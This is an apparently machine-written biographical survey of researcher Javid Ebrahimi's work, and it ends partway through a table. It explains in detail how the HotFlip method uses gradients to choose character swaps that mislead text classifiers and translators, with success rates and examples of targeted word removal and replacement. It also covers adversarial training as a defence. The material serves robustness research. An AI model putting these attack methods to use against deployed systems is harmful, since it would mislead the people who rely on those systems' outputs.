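# Javid Ebrahimi: research career from the University of Oregon to Visa Research

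## Career, doctoral work and collaborators

Javid Ebrahimi is a researcher in natural language processing who completed a doctorate at the University of Oregon in December 2018 and then worked at Visa Research. Ebrahimi is best known for HotFlip, a method for finding the few characters in a text whose replacement will most mislead a neural network. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) found that a handful of these changes greatly lowers a classifier's accuracy. TextAttack, a software library of attacks on language models, includes the method as a ready-made recipe with Ebrahimi's name in the title. Ebrahimi's other papers cover relations between words, the stance people take in tweets, and how Transformers (the networks behind today's language models) handle nested structure.

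### Tehran and the first years in Oregon

The fullest account of Ebrahimi's early career is the curriculum vitae at the front of the dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018). Ebrahimi earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering from the University of Tehran in 2008 and a master's in the same subject from Tarbiat Modares University in 2012. In 2018, Ebrahimi received a second master's, in computer science, and a doctorate from the University of Oregon. The CV lists only university jobs, first as a teaching assistant from autumn 2013 to spring 2014 and then as a research assistant until autumn 2018. The department named Ebrahimi its best graduate teaching fellow for 2013, and Ebrahimi received a SIGIR travel grant in 2016.

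The computer science bibliography dblp lists two papers from before Oregon on its *Javid Ebrahimi* page, both from 2012 and both with Mohammad Saniee Abadeh as the only co-author. "A New Parametric Estimation Method for Graph-based Clustering" is a five-page workshop paper. Graph-based clustering treats items as points in a network and groups them by looking for densely linked regions. The other paper concerns semi-supervised clustering, in which a little labelled data guides the grouping. The dissertation's publication list starts in 2015 and includes neither paper, so the attribution rests on dblp, and bibliographies sometimes merge people with the same name. But the dissertation's list also omits a 2017 paper on rumours that Ebrahimi certainly co-wrote with both doctoral advisers, so the omission of the 2012 papers is only weak evidence against the attribution. Their date also fits the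 Tehran master's degree.

Ebrahimi's first substantial work at Oregon was a directed research project, finished in December 2014. Dejing Dou chaired the committee, with Daniel Lowd and Reza Rejaie as members, and all three later served on the dissertation committee. The project report, *Chain Based RNN for Relation Classification* (2014), proposed a neural network to classify how two things named in a sentence are related, for instance as cause and effect. A conference version appeared in 2015. Papers on stance in tweets followed in 2016, along with several on how physical activity spreads through a health social network. Ebrahimi turned to adversarial examples in 2017.

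### How a text classifier works, and how to attack one

A neural network works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. The 2014 project report describes the usual method. Each word in a vocabulary has its own column in a large table called the embedding matrix. The column is the word's vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that training can adjust along with the rest of the network. To look up a word, the network in effect multiplies the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's position and zeros everywhere else. A character-level model uses an alphabet instead of a vocabulary and builds each word from its letters.

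The vectors then pass through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and maps the result to a fixed range, for example with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)), where x is the input and θ the unit's weights. At the end, a classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, such as business, sport or world news.

The loss measures how wrong a model's output is. Under the common cross-entropy loss, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight or input value. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the output. Training uses the gradient for the weights to adjust them repeatedly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the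 gradient for the input to change the input in the direction that raises the loss.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. The University of Oregon's *Faculty Profile* of Lowd describes one from the 2018 work, in which changing "mood" to "mooP" made a classifier label a world news story as science and technology.

For images the recipe is fairly direct. If J is the loss, x the input and δ a small change to it, then

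J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇ₓJ(x),

where ∇ₓJ(x) is the gradient for the input. To raise the loss quickly, the attacker picks a δ that points along the gradient, which for a photograph means making some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker. Text does not allow this. A letter cannot become three per cent more like a P, and adding a small δ to a one-hot vector almost always gives something that corresponds to no letter at all. The attacker has to jump from one valid character to another, and the number of possible jumps grows very fast with the length of the text and the number of changes. Much of Ebrahimi's doctoral work concerns how to use the gradient anyway, as a guide to which jumps to make.

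A white-box attack has access to the model's internals and uses its weights and gradients. A black-box attack sees only the model's outputs, or uses no information from the model, as when someone adds random typos to a text. Most attacks on language systems before 2018 were black-box, which Ebrahimi attributes to the difficulty of searching over discrete changes. The dissertation treats the damage from a white-box attack as an upper bound on what a black-box attacker could do. In practice, the bound depends on the quality of the search, because gradients only estimate the effect of a change and a white-box attacker can miss the most damaging one.

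The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples or from worst-case noise added to its inputs. The dissertation writes the goal as

min over θ of max over δ of J_θ(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, and ε is the maximum size of the change. The inner step finds the most harmful change within that limit, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang trace the history of the idea in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021). Goodfellow and colleagues made each adversarial example with a single gradient step, and early versions of the defence mixed these examples with ordinary data. Madry and colleagues took many smaller steps from random starting points and left out the ordinary examples. Neither method comes with a guarantee for a neural network, because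 the inner problem has many local peaks and a gradient search may stop at one that is not the highest.

### The dissertation

Ebrahimi opens the dissertation by writing that people have discussed the dangers of machine intelligence since the field began, while "the dangers of machine stupidity are often disregarded". Ebrahimi gives the examples of a self-driving car that makes a deadly mistake and a fraud detector whose failure costs a business millions. A third example is from 2017, when Facebook's translation system rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "murder them", which led to a wrongful arrest. According to the dissertation, the system had mistaken the word for another that differs by one character. No attacker was involved, and Ebrahimi uses the case to argue that studying worst-case errors should also help with ordinary typos.

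By 2018 there was a large literature on adversarial examples for images but very little on models whose input is discrete. Ebrahimi therefore studied how easily an attacker could mislead neural networks that work on text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as users and their contacts), and how to make those networks harder to mislead. The dissertation develops attacks first and then defences. Ebrahimi builds a white-box attack on text in chapter III and compares white-box with black-box attacks, mainly in machine translation, in chapter IV. Chapter IV also adds attacks with narrower aims than general damage, one to remove a particular word from the translation and another to insert a particular word. Chapters V and VI apply the same approach to graphs.

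Ebrahimi covers defences for graphs separately, in Chapter VI, because the standard defence is too slow for them. That defence generates new adversarial examples throughout training, which is practical for text. In a graph, finding the worst change to one item's links requires a search over all the other items, and training would have to repeat that search for every item. Ebrahimi therefore looks for faster substitutes, such as making small changes to the items' features instead of their links.

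Chapters III and IV of the dissertation include material from the two 2018 conference papers. The graph chapters have no note about previously published material, and dblp lists no separate paper on them, so that half of the work seems to have appeared only in the dissertation.

Lowd and Dou signed as co-chairs, Rejaie as a core member, and Yashar Ahmadian as the institutional representative. The dissertation's title and approval pages both give December 2018. The university's repository lists it as Ebrahimi (2019), with an issue date of 30 April 2019. The repository received and released the file that same day, so the later date almost certainly marks the deposit rather than the degree.

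### The advisers and the grant

Lowd had been attacking classifiers for over a decade. His curriculum vitae (2023) lists a summer at Microsoft Research in 2004, where he worked with Christopher Meek on simple attacks against linear spam filters, which score an email by adding up a weight for each feature. The collaboration produced two papers in 2005. In part of that work, according to the dissertation, Lowd and Meek reverse-engineered a linear model's weights without full access to the model. Lowd later worked with Mohamad Ali Torkamani on classifiers that hold up against a worst-case opponent, including classifiers for linked data. For the models they studied, a mathematical trick turns the min-max problem into a single minimisation that a computer can solve exactly. The trick does not work for neural networks, so Ebrahimi in effect took over Lowd's old problem in a setting where it could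 not be solved exactly. Ebrahimi's interest in graphs probably also came from Lowd's earlier work.

Dou's influence shows earlier than Lowd's. Dou was Ebrahimi's only co-author on the 2015 relation paper, and Lowd's publication list includes several papers with Dou on related problems in information extraction (turning running text into structured facts), such as cleaning up an automatically extracted knowledge base. dblp lists no paper by Ebrahimi and Lowd together before 2016, when they and Dou wrote about stance in tweets. Anyi Rao joined the three for HotFlip, the only work dblp lists by both Ebrahimi and Rao.

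The dissertation acknowledges one funding source, Army Research Office grant W911NF-15-1-0265. This is probably the Young Investigator Award that Lowd won from that office in 2015, since the "15" in the grant number matches the year.

Lowd also did much of the explaining to the public. In June 2018, Lowd wrote an article for *The Conversation* on whether Facebook could use AI against online abuse, and *Scientific American* reprinted it. Under press coverage, Lowd's curriculum vitae lists a story in *The Register* from the same month about how a typo can turn an AI translator against its users. The story's subject and date suggest that it covered the translation paper that Ebrahimi led.

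### Visa Research, and where the record stops

Ebrahimi's earliest dated link to Visa is a patent, *Methods and Systems for Graph-Based Cross-Domain Restaurant Recommendation* (Dong, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022), which continues an application from 20 November 2019, eleven months after the doctorate. The system recommends restaurants to a traveller in an unfamiliar city using only card payments, without ratings or reviews. It links two restaurants when enough of the same cardholders have visited both, accounts for the distance between them, and turns the resulting graph into vectors that a neural network can compare. Ebrahimi had probably joined Visa by November 2019, though a patent filing does not give a starting date.

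The papers are firmer evidence of Ebrahimi's employment at Visa Research. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, October 2020) lists all three at Visa Research in Palo Alto, California. Ebrahimi has the same employer on two later papers. *Online Multi-horizon Transaction Metric Estimation with Multi-modal Learning in Payment Networks* (Yeh, Zhuang and colleagues, September 2021) describes a system for forecasting payment activity country by country, and *Embedding Compression with Hashing for Efficient Representation Learning in Large-Scale Graph* (Yeh, Gu and colleagues, August 2022) is about fitting very large graphs into a graphics processor's memory.

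At Visa, Ebrahimi studied both payments and how language models work. The payments papers have long author lists with Ebrahimi in the middle. Ebrahimi was first author of the small-team papers on language models, written with Dhruv Gelda and Wei Zhang in 2020 and with Hao Yang and Zhang in 2021. Zhang is the last author on all five papers that Ebrahimi wrote with Visa colleagues, a position that in computer science often goes to the senior researcher.

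In November 2022, Ebrahimi's listed affiliation changes to the University of Oregon in *MEE* (Pouran Ben Veyseh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022), a dataset for training programs to pick out events in eight languages. This is thin evidence of a return to academic life. The paper gives a personal e-mail address for Ebrahimi and university addresses for the other two Oregon authors. Pouran Ben Veyseh had already written the 2017 rumour paper with Ebrahimi, Dou and Lowd, and a collaboration with the old department, under the old affiliation, would explain the listing just as well. Ebrahimi may also have left Visa during 2022, since affiliations on published papers lag behind events.

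There is little record of Ebrahimi's work after that. dblp, as updated in October 2025, lists nothing by Ebrahimi after 2022. Patent Leaderboard's *Javid Ebrahimi* page lists three Visa patents. Two are for the restaurant system, and the third, from June 2025, is for a way to reduce the effect of biased datasets on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Patents are often granted years after filing, so the last date doesn't show where Ebrahimi was working in 2025. None of these records names a later employer.

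## Early papers on relations between words and stance in tweets

Before turning to adversarial examples, Ebrahimi worked on getting models to analyse text correctly. The 2015 paper on relations between words and two 2016 papers on stance in tweets all use data from SemEval, a series of competitions in which organisers score teams' systems for the same language task on the same test set.

### Relations along the shortest path

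In relation classification, a system has to relate two nouns, called entities, that are already marked in each sentence. In "those cancers were caused by radiation exposures", the entities are "cancers" and "exposures". *SemEval-2010 Task 8* (Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset, which comes from a 2010 competition and has 8,000 sentences for training and 2,717 for testing. There are nine relations, such as content and container (honey in a bottle) or member and collection (trees in a forest), plus a catch-all class, Other. Systems also have to get the direction of the relation right, and the official score is the average F1 over the nine relations, excluding Other. The task is not easy for people either. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the candidate sentences for content and container but only 58% of those for entity and origin.

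Ebrahimi and Dou used a recursive neural network, which builds a vector for a group of words by combining two vectors at a time:

p = tanh(W[c₁; c₂] + b).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of the two parts, and [c₁; c₂] is c₁ stacked on c₂. W is a table of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Each word's vector has 50 numbers, so W turns the 100 stacked numbers back into 50. The result p is the same size as its parts, so the network can combine it with another vector. A classifier predicts the relation from the last vector.

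Earlier recursive networks combined words in the order set by a constituency tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Such a tree includes many words irrelevant to the relation. Ebrahimi and Dou instead used a dependency graph, which links each word directly to the word it depends on, such as a noun to its verb. They kept only the words on the shortest path between the two entities.

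A dependency graph has no phrases, so it isn't obvious where to combine words. Ebrahimi and Dou borrowed the idea of a chain from linguistics. Three words form a chain if one is directly above the other two in the graph, or if they form a line with each directly above the next. In a sentence about a child being wrapped into a cradle, "wrapped into cradle" is a chain, but "child was" is not, because both words are directly below "wrapped", which is left out.

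One of their examples begins "The hidden camera, found by a security guard, was hidden in a" and goes on to a small box at a cash machine. The entities are "camera" and "box", and the path between them is

camera → found ← hidden ← in ← box.

The network starts from the entities and works towards the word at the top of the path, here "found". It combines "in" with "box", then "hidden" with the result. It also combines "camera" with "found", and a last step joins the two halves. That makes four compositions, 86% fewer than the constituency tree needs, which implies about 28 for the tree. The network has to use whatever path the parser supplies, and this one looks like a parsing error. "Found" belongs to the aside about the guard, and a correct parse would probably link "camera" directly to the main verb, "hidden".

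On the 2010 data, the chain network scored an F1 of 79.68, against 79.4 for the best rival recursive network. With three kinds of information about the entities added (part of speech, type of name and WordNet category), it scored 82.66, against 82.4 for a rival with the same additions. The best competition entry, which used a dozen or so hand-built features and resources, scored 82.2. These gains are small. On 2,717 sentences, a gap of 0.28 points amounts to roughly eight sentences. Ebrahimi and Dou compared each system's best run and did not test for significance.

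A more informative comparison is with a plain recursive network that has the same number of weights but follows the constituency tree. It scored 74.8, almost five points lower. The path may not account for all of that difference, since the chain network also used a few simple features, such as the distance between the entities. Ebrahimi and Dou also tried more elaborate ways of ordering the compositions, but the simple fixed rule did best. The score was 78.78 when a second network chose the order and 77.36 when the top word took part in two compositions.

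The stronger argument for the chain network is speed. The main alternative, the matrix-vector network, gives every word a 50-by-50 matrix as well as a vector, so it has about 50 times as many weights. The chain network needed a sixth as many tanh calculations and ran 3.21 times faster on the 2010 data. On a second dataset, about interactions between drugs in medical texts, it ran 1.95 times faster and had an F1 of 68.64, compared with 67.84 for the matrix-vector network. The two networks were about equally accurate when the entities were fewer than five words apart, and the chain network did better as the distance grew, as one would expect if the benefit comes from skipping irrelevant words.

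A separate system has to find the entities before the method can be used. Other researchers soon passed its score. In *Improved Relation Classification by Deep Recurrent Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2016) reached 86.1 with a deeper network on the same kind of path. They described the chain network as "slightly better than a sentence-wide network". *Enriching Pre-trained Language Model with Entity Information for Relation Classification* (2019) reports 89.25 with BERT, a Transformer already trained on a large body of text. *Reviewing Labels* (2022) reports 90.5.

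Newer and much larger models have not changed the score much. Vasile, Apostol and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, measured 88.0 for a fine-tuned model with 31 billion weights and 65.5 for the same model given only a written instruction. Their average appears to include the difficult Other class. Without it, their figures for the separate relations average about 90 for the fine-tuned model, though they did not score direction. There has been clearer progress on the old limit on entities. When the fine-tuned model had to find both entities and the relation, it got all three right in 72% of the English sentences.

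### Stance towards Trump without labelled tweets

Stance classification is deciding whether a text's author is for, against or neutral towards a named target. It differs from judging whether the text is positive or negative. For example, the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is positive, but its author is probably against Donald Trump.

That example comes from *SemEval-2016 Task 6* by Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016), who organised the first competition on stance in tweets. At least eight people labelled each tweet, and the organisers kept only tweets on which at least 60% agreed. Task A covered atheism, climate change, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and legal abortion, with 2,914 labelled tweets for training and 1,249 for testing. Task B tested stance towards Trump on 707 tweets. For training, teams received about 78,000 unlabelled tweets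 about him but no labelled ones, and they could label a handful of hashtags by hand but not tweets. The score for both tasks is the average of the F1 for "favour" and the F1 for "against". The average includes no F1 for neutral tweets, but labelling one as "favour" or "against" still lowers a system's score.

*Weakly Supervised Tweet Stance Classification by Relational Bootstrapping* (Ebrahimi, Dou and Lowd, 2016) starts Task B with a short list of seed patterns. Phrases such as "make America great again" and "I'm voting Trump" mark a tweet as favourable, while "racist", "bigot", "idiot" and "hair" mark it as hostile. Of the 21,000 tweets left after filtering, the seeds labelled 1,100 as favourable and 1,490 as hostile. Some of these labels are wrong. For example, "His #MakeAmericaGreatAgain #Tag is a bummer" is labelled as favourable.

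The next step uses the network around the tweets to find more examples. The team collected follower lists from Twitter and wrote down three soft rules:

- An author shares the stance of their own tweets.
- Friends, meaning users who follow each other, have the same stance.
- Tweets with similar wording express the same stance.

A soft rule can be broken at a cost. Each tweet and each user gets a number between 0 and 1 for each label, and the numbers for the two labels add up to one. If t is a tweet's value for a label and u is its author's value for the same label, the penalty is

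max(0, t − u).

If a tweet has a value of 0.9 for "against" and its author has 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. For "favour" the values are 0.1 and 0.4, so t − u is negative and the penalty is zero. If the author's value for "against" rises to 0.9, both penalties are zero. The rule for friends has the same form. For two similar tweets, the model multiplies the penalty by their similarity, so a gap of 0.3 between tweets with a similarity of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.24.

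The model, a hinge-loss Markov random field, is solved by finding the values that minimize the weighted sum of all these penalties. Finding the best all-or-nothing labels for a large network is generally intractable, but allowing fractional values makes the problem convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A confident prediction for a tweet can then shift the prediction for its author towards the same stance, which can in turn shift the predictions for the author's friends and other tweets.

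Ebrahimi and colleagues added tweets to the training set when their value passed 0.52 for "favour" or 0.56 for "against". The team chose these low thresholds using the labelled tweets from Task A, so the method relied on some hand-labelled data, though none about Trump. This added 960 favourable and 780 hostile tweets. The organisers had not identified who wrote the test tweets, so the team could not use the network at test time. They instead trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), on the text of the enlarged set. The table gives its scores on the 707 test tweets.

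| Training data or system | F1, favour | F1, against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A tweets on other targets | 18.42 | 38.45 | 28.43 |
| Seed patterns alone | 30.43 | 59.52 | 44.97 |
| Seeds plus more tweets by the same authors | 47.67 | 57.53 | 52.60 |
| Seeds plus relational harvest | 52.14 | 59.26 | 55.70 |
| Relational harvest, with a rule for neutral tweets | 54.27 | 60.77 | 57.52 |
| Best competition system | 57.39 | 55.17 | 56.28 |

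Collecting tweets with the relational model raised the average by almost 11 points over using the seeds alone, and all of the gain was on the favourable side. Adding more tweets by users the seeds had already found gave 7.6 of those points without the full network, and the relational model added another 3.1.

The lead over the best competition system depends on the last rule. Without it, the classifier never predicts "neither", the correct label for 37% of the test tweets, and scores 55.70, just below the competition system's 56.28. The rule assigns "neither" to any tweet that contains none of the seed patterns and none of the 100 most heavily weighted phrases in the training set, which raises the score to 57.52. The comparison is still reasonable because the competition system also had a rule, which randomly labeled some of its less certain cases "neither".

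Repeating the study would be harder now because Twitter has restricted free access to its data. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) lost their research access while still collecting tweets for *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*.

### Sentiment, target and stance in one model

A tweet in the Trump data may really be about Clinton or Ted Cruz, a problem that the team raised at the end of the paper but that the seed method does not address. A month later, in *A Joint Sentiment-Target-Stance Model for Stance Classification in Tweets*, Ebrahimi, Dou and Lowd (2016) included a tweet's target and sentiment in the model. They based this on the observation that most of the informative words in a tweet either indicate a topic, like "Christian" or "campaign", or express a feeling, like "murder" or "enjoyed".

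The model gives each possible stance y an energy, and a lower energy means a better fit:

E(y | x, s, t) = −Σₖ xₖ (λ¹(s, k, y) + λ²(t, k, y)).

Here xₖ is 1 if the tweet contains feature k, a short run of words or letters, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ¹ measures how well the feature fits stance y when the tweet's sentiment is s, and λ² measures how well it fits when the target is t. The model adds up the two weights for every feature in the tweet and reverses the sign to get E. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of −E for each stance and divides by the total.

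For example, a tweet against legal abortion might have only two features, "abortion" and "murder". If their weights (invented here) add up to 1.8 for "against", 0.2 for "favour" and 0.4 for "neither", the probability of "against" is e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^0.2 + e^0.4), or about 0.69.

A single joint model covers all five targets in Task A, so what it learns about hostile words on one target can help with another. It scored 71.03, compared with 68.98 for the strongest baseline, the organisers' SVM with a separate classifier for each target, and 67.82 for the competition winner. The scores are close because always picking the most common stance for each target already gets 65.22. Averaging the five targets' separate scores widens the gaps between systems, with 61.40 for the joint model and 58.01 for the SVM.

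Two things make the joint model's lead less secure. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) reports an improved SVM that uses extra information from unlabelled tweets and scores 70.3, which cuts the gap to 0.7 points. The joint model also needs a sentiment label for every test tweet, and Ebrahimi and colleagues do not state where those labels came from in Task A, for which human sentiment labels existed. If they used the human labels, the model had information that the SVM lacked. Without sentiment, the model scored 69.55, only slightly above the baseline. Sentiment helped most on Clinton, where the score rose from 63.91 to 74.48, and slightly lowered the score on abortion.

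Sentiment alone doesn't determine stance. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko matched correct sentiment labels to stances in the most favourable way for each target and scored only 57.2. Stance is hardest to predict when a tweet's opinion is about someone or something other than the target, as in about a third of the dataset. On those tweets the joint model scored 46.44, compared with 76.36 when the opinion was about the target itself. Always choosing the most common stance scores 41.3 on the same tweets, so the model had learned little about what an opinion of one person implies about the stance towards another.

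Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried the model on the Trump tweets. They found 1,367 training examples through hashtags, used an automatic sentiment analyser, and replaced targets with four automatically found topics. A discriminative version, which learns only to predict the stance from the text, scored 47.51. A generative version, which also learns how the text varies with stance, scored much higher, at 56.73. That is just above the competition's 56.28, but below the 57.52 from relational bootstrapping and the 58.03 from a neural network by Augenstein and colleagues.

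The team's tentative explanation is that hashtags capture only a small part of what people write about Trump, and no neutral tweets, and that generative models often do better with little data. Wrong labels alone don't seem to be the reason, because the discriminative version still did better when the team deliberately corrupted 5% of the labels in Task A. The team left a detailed analysis for later.

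In 2025 and 2026, researchers often ask a large language model to label a text's stance toward a target, giving it few or no training examples. Beck and colleagues found that adding a short description of the target usually helps. Adding the tweet author's other tweets, the source of much of Ebrahimi's gain in 2016, helped on only one of three datasets. Tweets that don't mention the target or are mainly about something else remain difficult. Niu and Zhang (2026) found in *SICI* that neither looking up background information nor having several models debate the answer improved accuracy on the hardest of the 2016 tweets.

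## The 2018 papers on adversarial text

The papers on relations and stance measured how often a model is right about ordinary text. From 2017, Ebrahimi studied how badly a model can go wrong when someone chooses the text to mislead it. Ebrahimi notes in the dissertation that spammers have been altering their emails to get past filters since the late 1990s. Ebrahimi also cites a 2017 finding by Hosseini and colleagues about Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a comment is. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" cut one comment's score from 84% to 20%.

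Most such attacks relied on random typos or knowledge of one particular task. Ebrahimi argued for a white-box attack on the grounds that these methods can miss a model's worst failures. Using gradients to attack text was difficult because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a character can only be swapped whole.

### How HotFlip chooses a change

In his dissertation, Ebrahimi credits Papernot and colleagues with the first white-box attack on text, in 2016. They added noise to a word's vector and then looked for a real word near the result. This misled the classifier but often produced nonsense, such as "Excellent wouldn't rent this" in place of "I wouldn't rent this". HotFlip instead estimates the effect of each possible swap directly.

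It does so through the one-hot vectors that represent the characters. Suppose a position in the text holds character a, and the attacker is considering character b. The swap takes 1 away from the entry for a and adds 1 to the entry for b. If J is the loss and x is the one-hot vector at that position, the estimated rise in the loss is

∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

The derivative for b exists even though b isn't in the text, because the network multiplies the whole one-hot vector by its table of character vectors. One run of the model and one gradient computation therefore give an estimate for every swap at every position.

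The "mooP" example comes from a headline about the Soweto township marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". Suppose the derivatives at the last letter of "mood" are 0.3 for d, 0.7 for t and 1.9 for P (these numbers are invented). Changing d to t would raise the loss by an estimated 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and changing it to P would raise it by 1.9 − 0.3 = 1.6. The attacker does this subtraction for every possible character change in the headline and picks the change with the largest result.

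In the experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the classifier gave the original headline a 57% probability of being world news. With "mooP" in place of "mood", it gave a 95% probability to science and technology. That leaves at most 5% for world news, so the loss rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0. Most typos have a smaller effect. In an example from the dissertation, changing "township" to "townshiq" only lowered the probability of world news to 52%, which raised the loss by about 0.09.

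Inserting a letter moves the rest of the word one place to the right, and deleting one moves it to the left, so HotFlip treats each edit as a series of swaps and adds up their estimates.

Misleading a classifier often takes several changes, and the best pair of changes may not include the best single one. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search of width b, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step and looks for the next change to each. The search needs on the order of b × r runs of the model, and as many gradient computations, to make up to r changes. Trying every change and measuring the exact loss would take about b × r × L × |V| runs, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a 44-character text and an 80-character alphabet, that is roughly 3,520 times as many runs.

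Ebrahimi timed the two approaches on texts of about that size. Both misled the classifier every time. The gradient search was about 90 times faster on average, even though it used a beam of 10 and the exact search used a beam of 5. The gradient search's estimates were good but not perfect, and it needed about one more change per text than the exact search. A single change was enough for 34% of texts with the gradient search and 59% with the exact search.

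### Results on news articles

The main target was a classifier that sorts news items into world, sport, business, and science and technology. One part of the network builds a vector for each word from its letters, and another reads those vectors in order. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained it on 120,000 items and attacked a tenth of the 7,600 test items. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in an item, but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that might change the meaning.

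HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the items, even when the team counted only wrong labels that the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In the dissertation's version of the experiment, random changes succeeded only 2.7% of the time at the same threshold.

Part of the explanation is how a character-level model handles unknown words. A word-level model uses one vector for every word outside its vocabulary, but a character-level model builds a vector for any string, and that vector may be close to an unrelated word's. After a one-character change, the closest words to "loral" (from "local") were "moral" and "coral", and the closest to "llps" (from "Alps") were "lips" and "laps".

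The changes mostly did not mislead people. The team showed 600 items to crowd workers, at least three per item. Half of the items had changes that misled the classifier every time. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. Every worker got the same four altered items wrong. Ebrahimi attributes most such errors to ambiguity in the news itself. One exception was an item about odd things for sale on eBay, where the attack had turned "PC museum" into "P\museul" and so removed the main clue that the item belonged under technology.

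These attacks did not carry over well to other models. When Ebrahimi gave successful examples to a second character-level classifier with a different design, its error rate was 12.20%, compared with 9.63% after the same number of random changes and 9.07% on the original text. An attacker without access to the news classifier's weights would therefore have gained little by attacking a similar model and reusing the results.

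As a defence, the team added HotFlip examples to the classifier's training data. To save time, they used only swaps and changed 20% of the characters in each training text at once, with a single gradient computation. The table compares this method with three other ways of training the classifier.

| Training | Error on clean text | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
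| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples also reduced the error on clean text, by about 47 items out of 7,600. But the attack still worked more than two times in three, and the team called the remaining error unacceptable. They attributed it mainly to the difference between the attack used in training, which made all its changes at once, and the one used in the test, which ran a full beam search.

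HotFlip can also swap whole words, but preserving the meaning is then much harder. For example, changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the predicted sentiment. The team therefore required the new word to have a similar vector and the same part of speech, and ruled out changes to very common words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps produced only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" in an otherwise hostile review misled the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues state on their conference poster that the word-level attack fails in most cases.

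### Removing and replacing words in a translation

A mistranslation can do more harm than a wrong label because it can make someone appear to have said something they didn't. The second 2018 paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), states this risk as its motive. It begins with the wrongful arrest that Ebrahimi also cites in the dissertation.

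Accounts of the mistranslation differ. The paper has "attack them", the dissertation has "murder them", and Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, has "hurt them". According to a *Haaretz* report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, the translation was "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Language Log also called the published explanation of the error puzzling, so Ebrahimi's account of a one-character mix-up may be too simple.

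Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou attacked systems that translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They first checked their gradient estimates by making the swap with the highest estimated rise in loss in every word of the German test set. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual rise in loss was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates put the sentences in the right order. The estimates are good enough to pick out promising changes, but individual ones can be quite inaccurate.

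The gradients gave little advantage when the aim was only to lower BLEU. With one insertion per word, the BLEU score for French fell to 4.74 under the white-box attack and 4.85 under random edits. The gap was wider for character swaps, at 4.27 and 6.98. Exchanging two neighbouring letters at random did slightly more damage than the white-box attack in German and Czech. The systems were so fragile that almost any edit to every word ruined the translation, and the team concluded that lowering BLEU was a poor way to compare attacks.

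Ebrahimi and his co-authors also proposed two narrower attacks. A controlled attack tries to remove one word from the translation, and a targeted attack tries to replace it with a specific word. Both use the same search with a different loss. To remove a word t, the attacker raises J(x, t), the loss on that word alone. To replace it with t′, the attacker lowers J(x, t′), which makes t′ more likely. A successful attack also has to leave the rest of the translation reasonably intact. The team measured this by comparing the result with an ideal translation in which only the chosen word had changed.

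The gradients made a clear difference on these tasks. The white-box attack changed an average of 1.9 characters to remove a word from a French talk's translation, while the random attack changed 7.7. The figures were 1.9 and 6.5 for German, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. These averages include every case in which the word disappeared, even if the rest of the translation got worse. The white-box attack also ran the French model about 2,300 times, compared with 8,900 for the random attack, but computing and sorting gradients took up most of the time saved.

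Replacing a word was harder. The team mostly aimed for the word that the system had ranked second, and succeeded less than a tenth as often when aiming for the word ranked 100th. One attack changed "competition" to "throwaway", but only by turning the German "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which is too garbled to pass for a typo. An easier one replaced "therapist" with "psychopath" in a sentence about a violin maker who is also a psychotherapist. These translators were weak, and even before the text was altered, the translation had described him as a "wizard maker".

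### Training a more robust translator

The team then trained translation systems on different kinds of altered text and tested each on clean text and five kinds of noise. The table gives BLEU scores for French on four of the six tests and the average over all six. "Natural" noise means common human typos and misspellings.

| Training | Clean | Natural noise | Random noise | White-box attack | Average of six |
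|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 4.75 | 5.36 | 15.95 |
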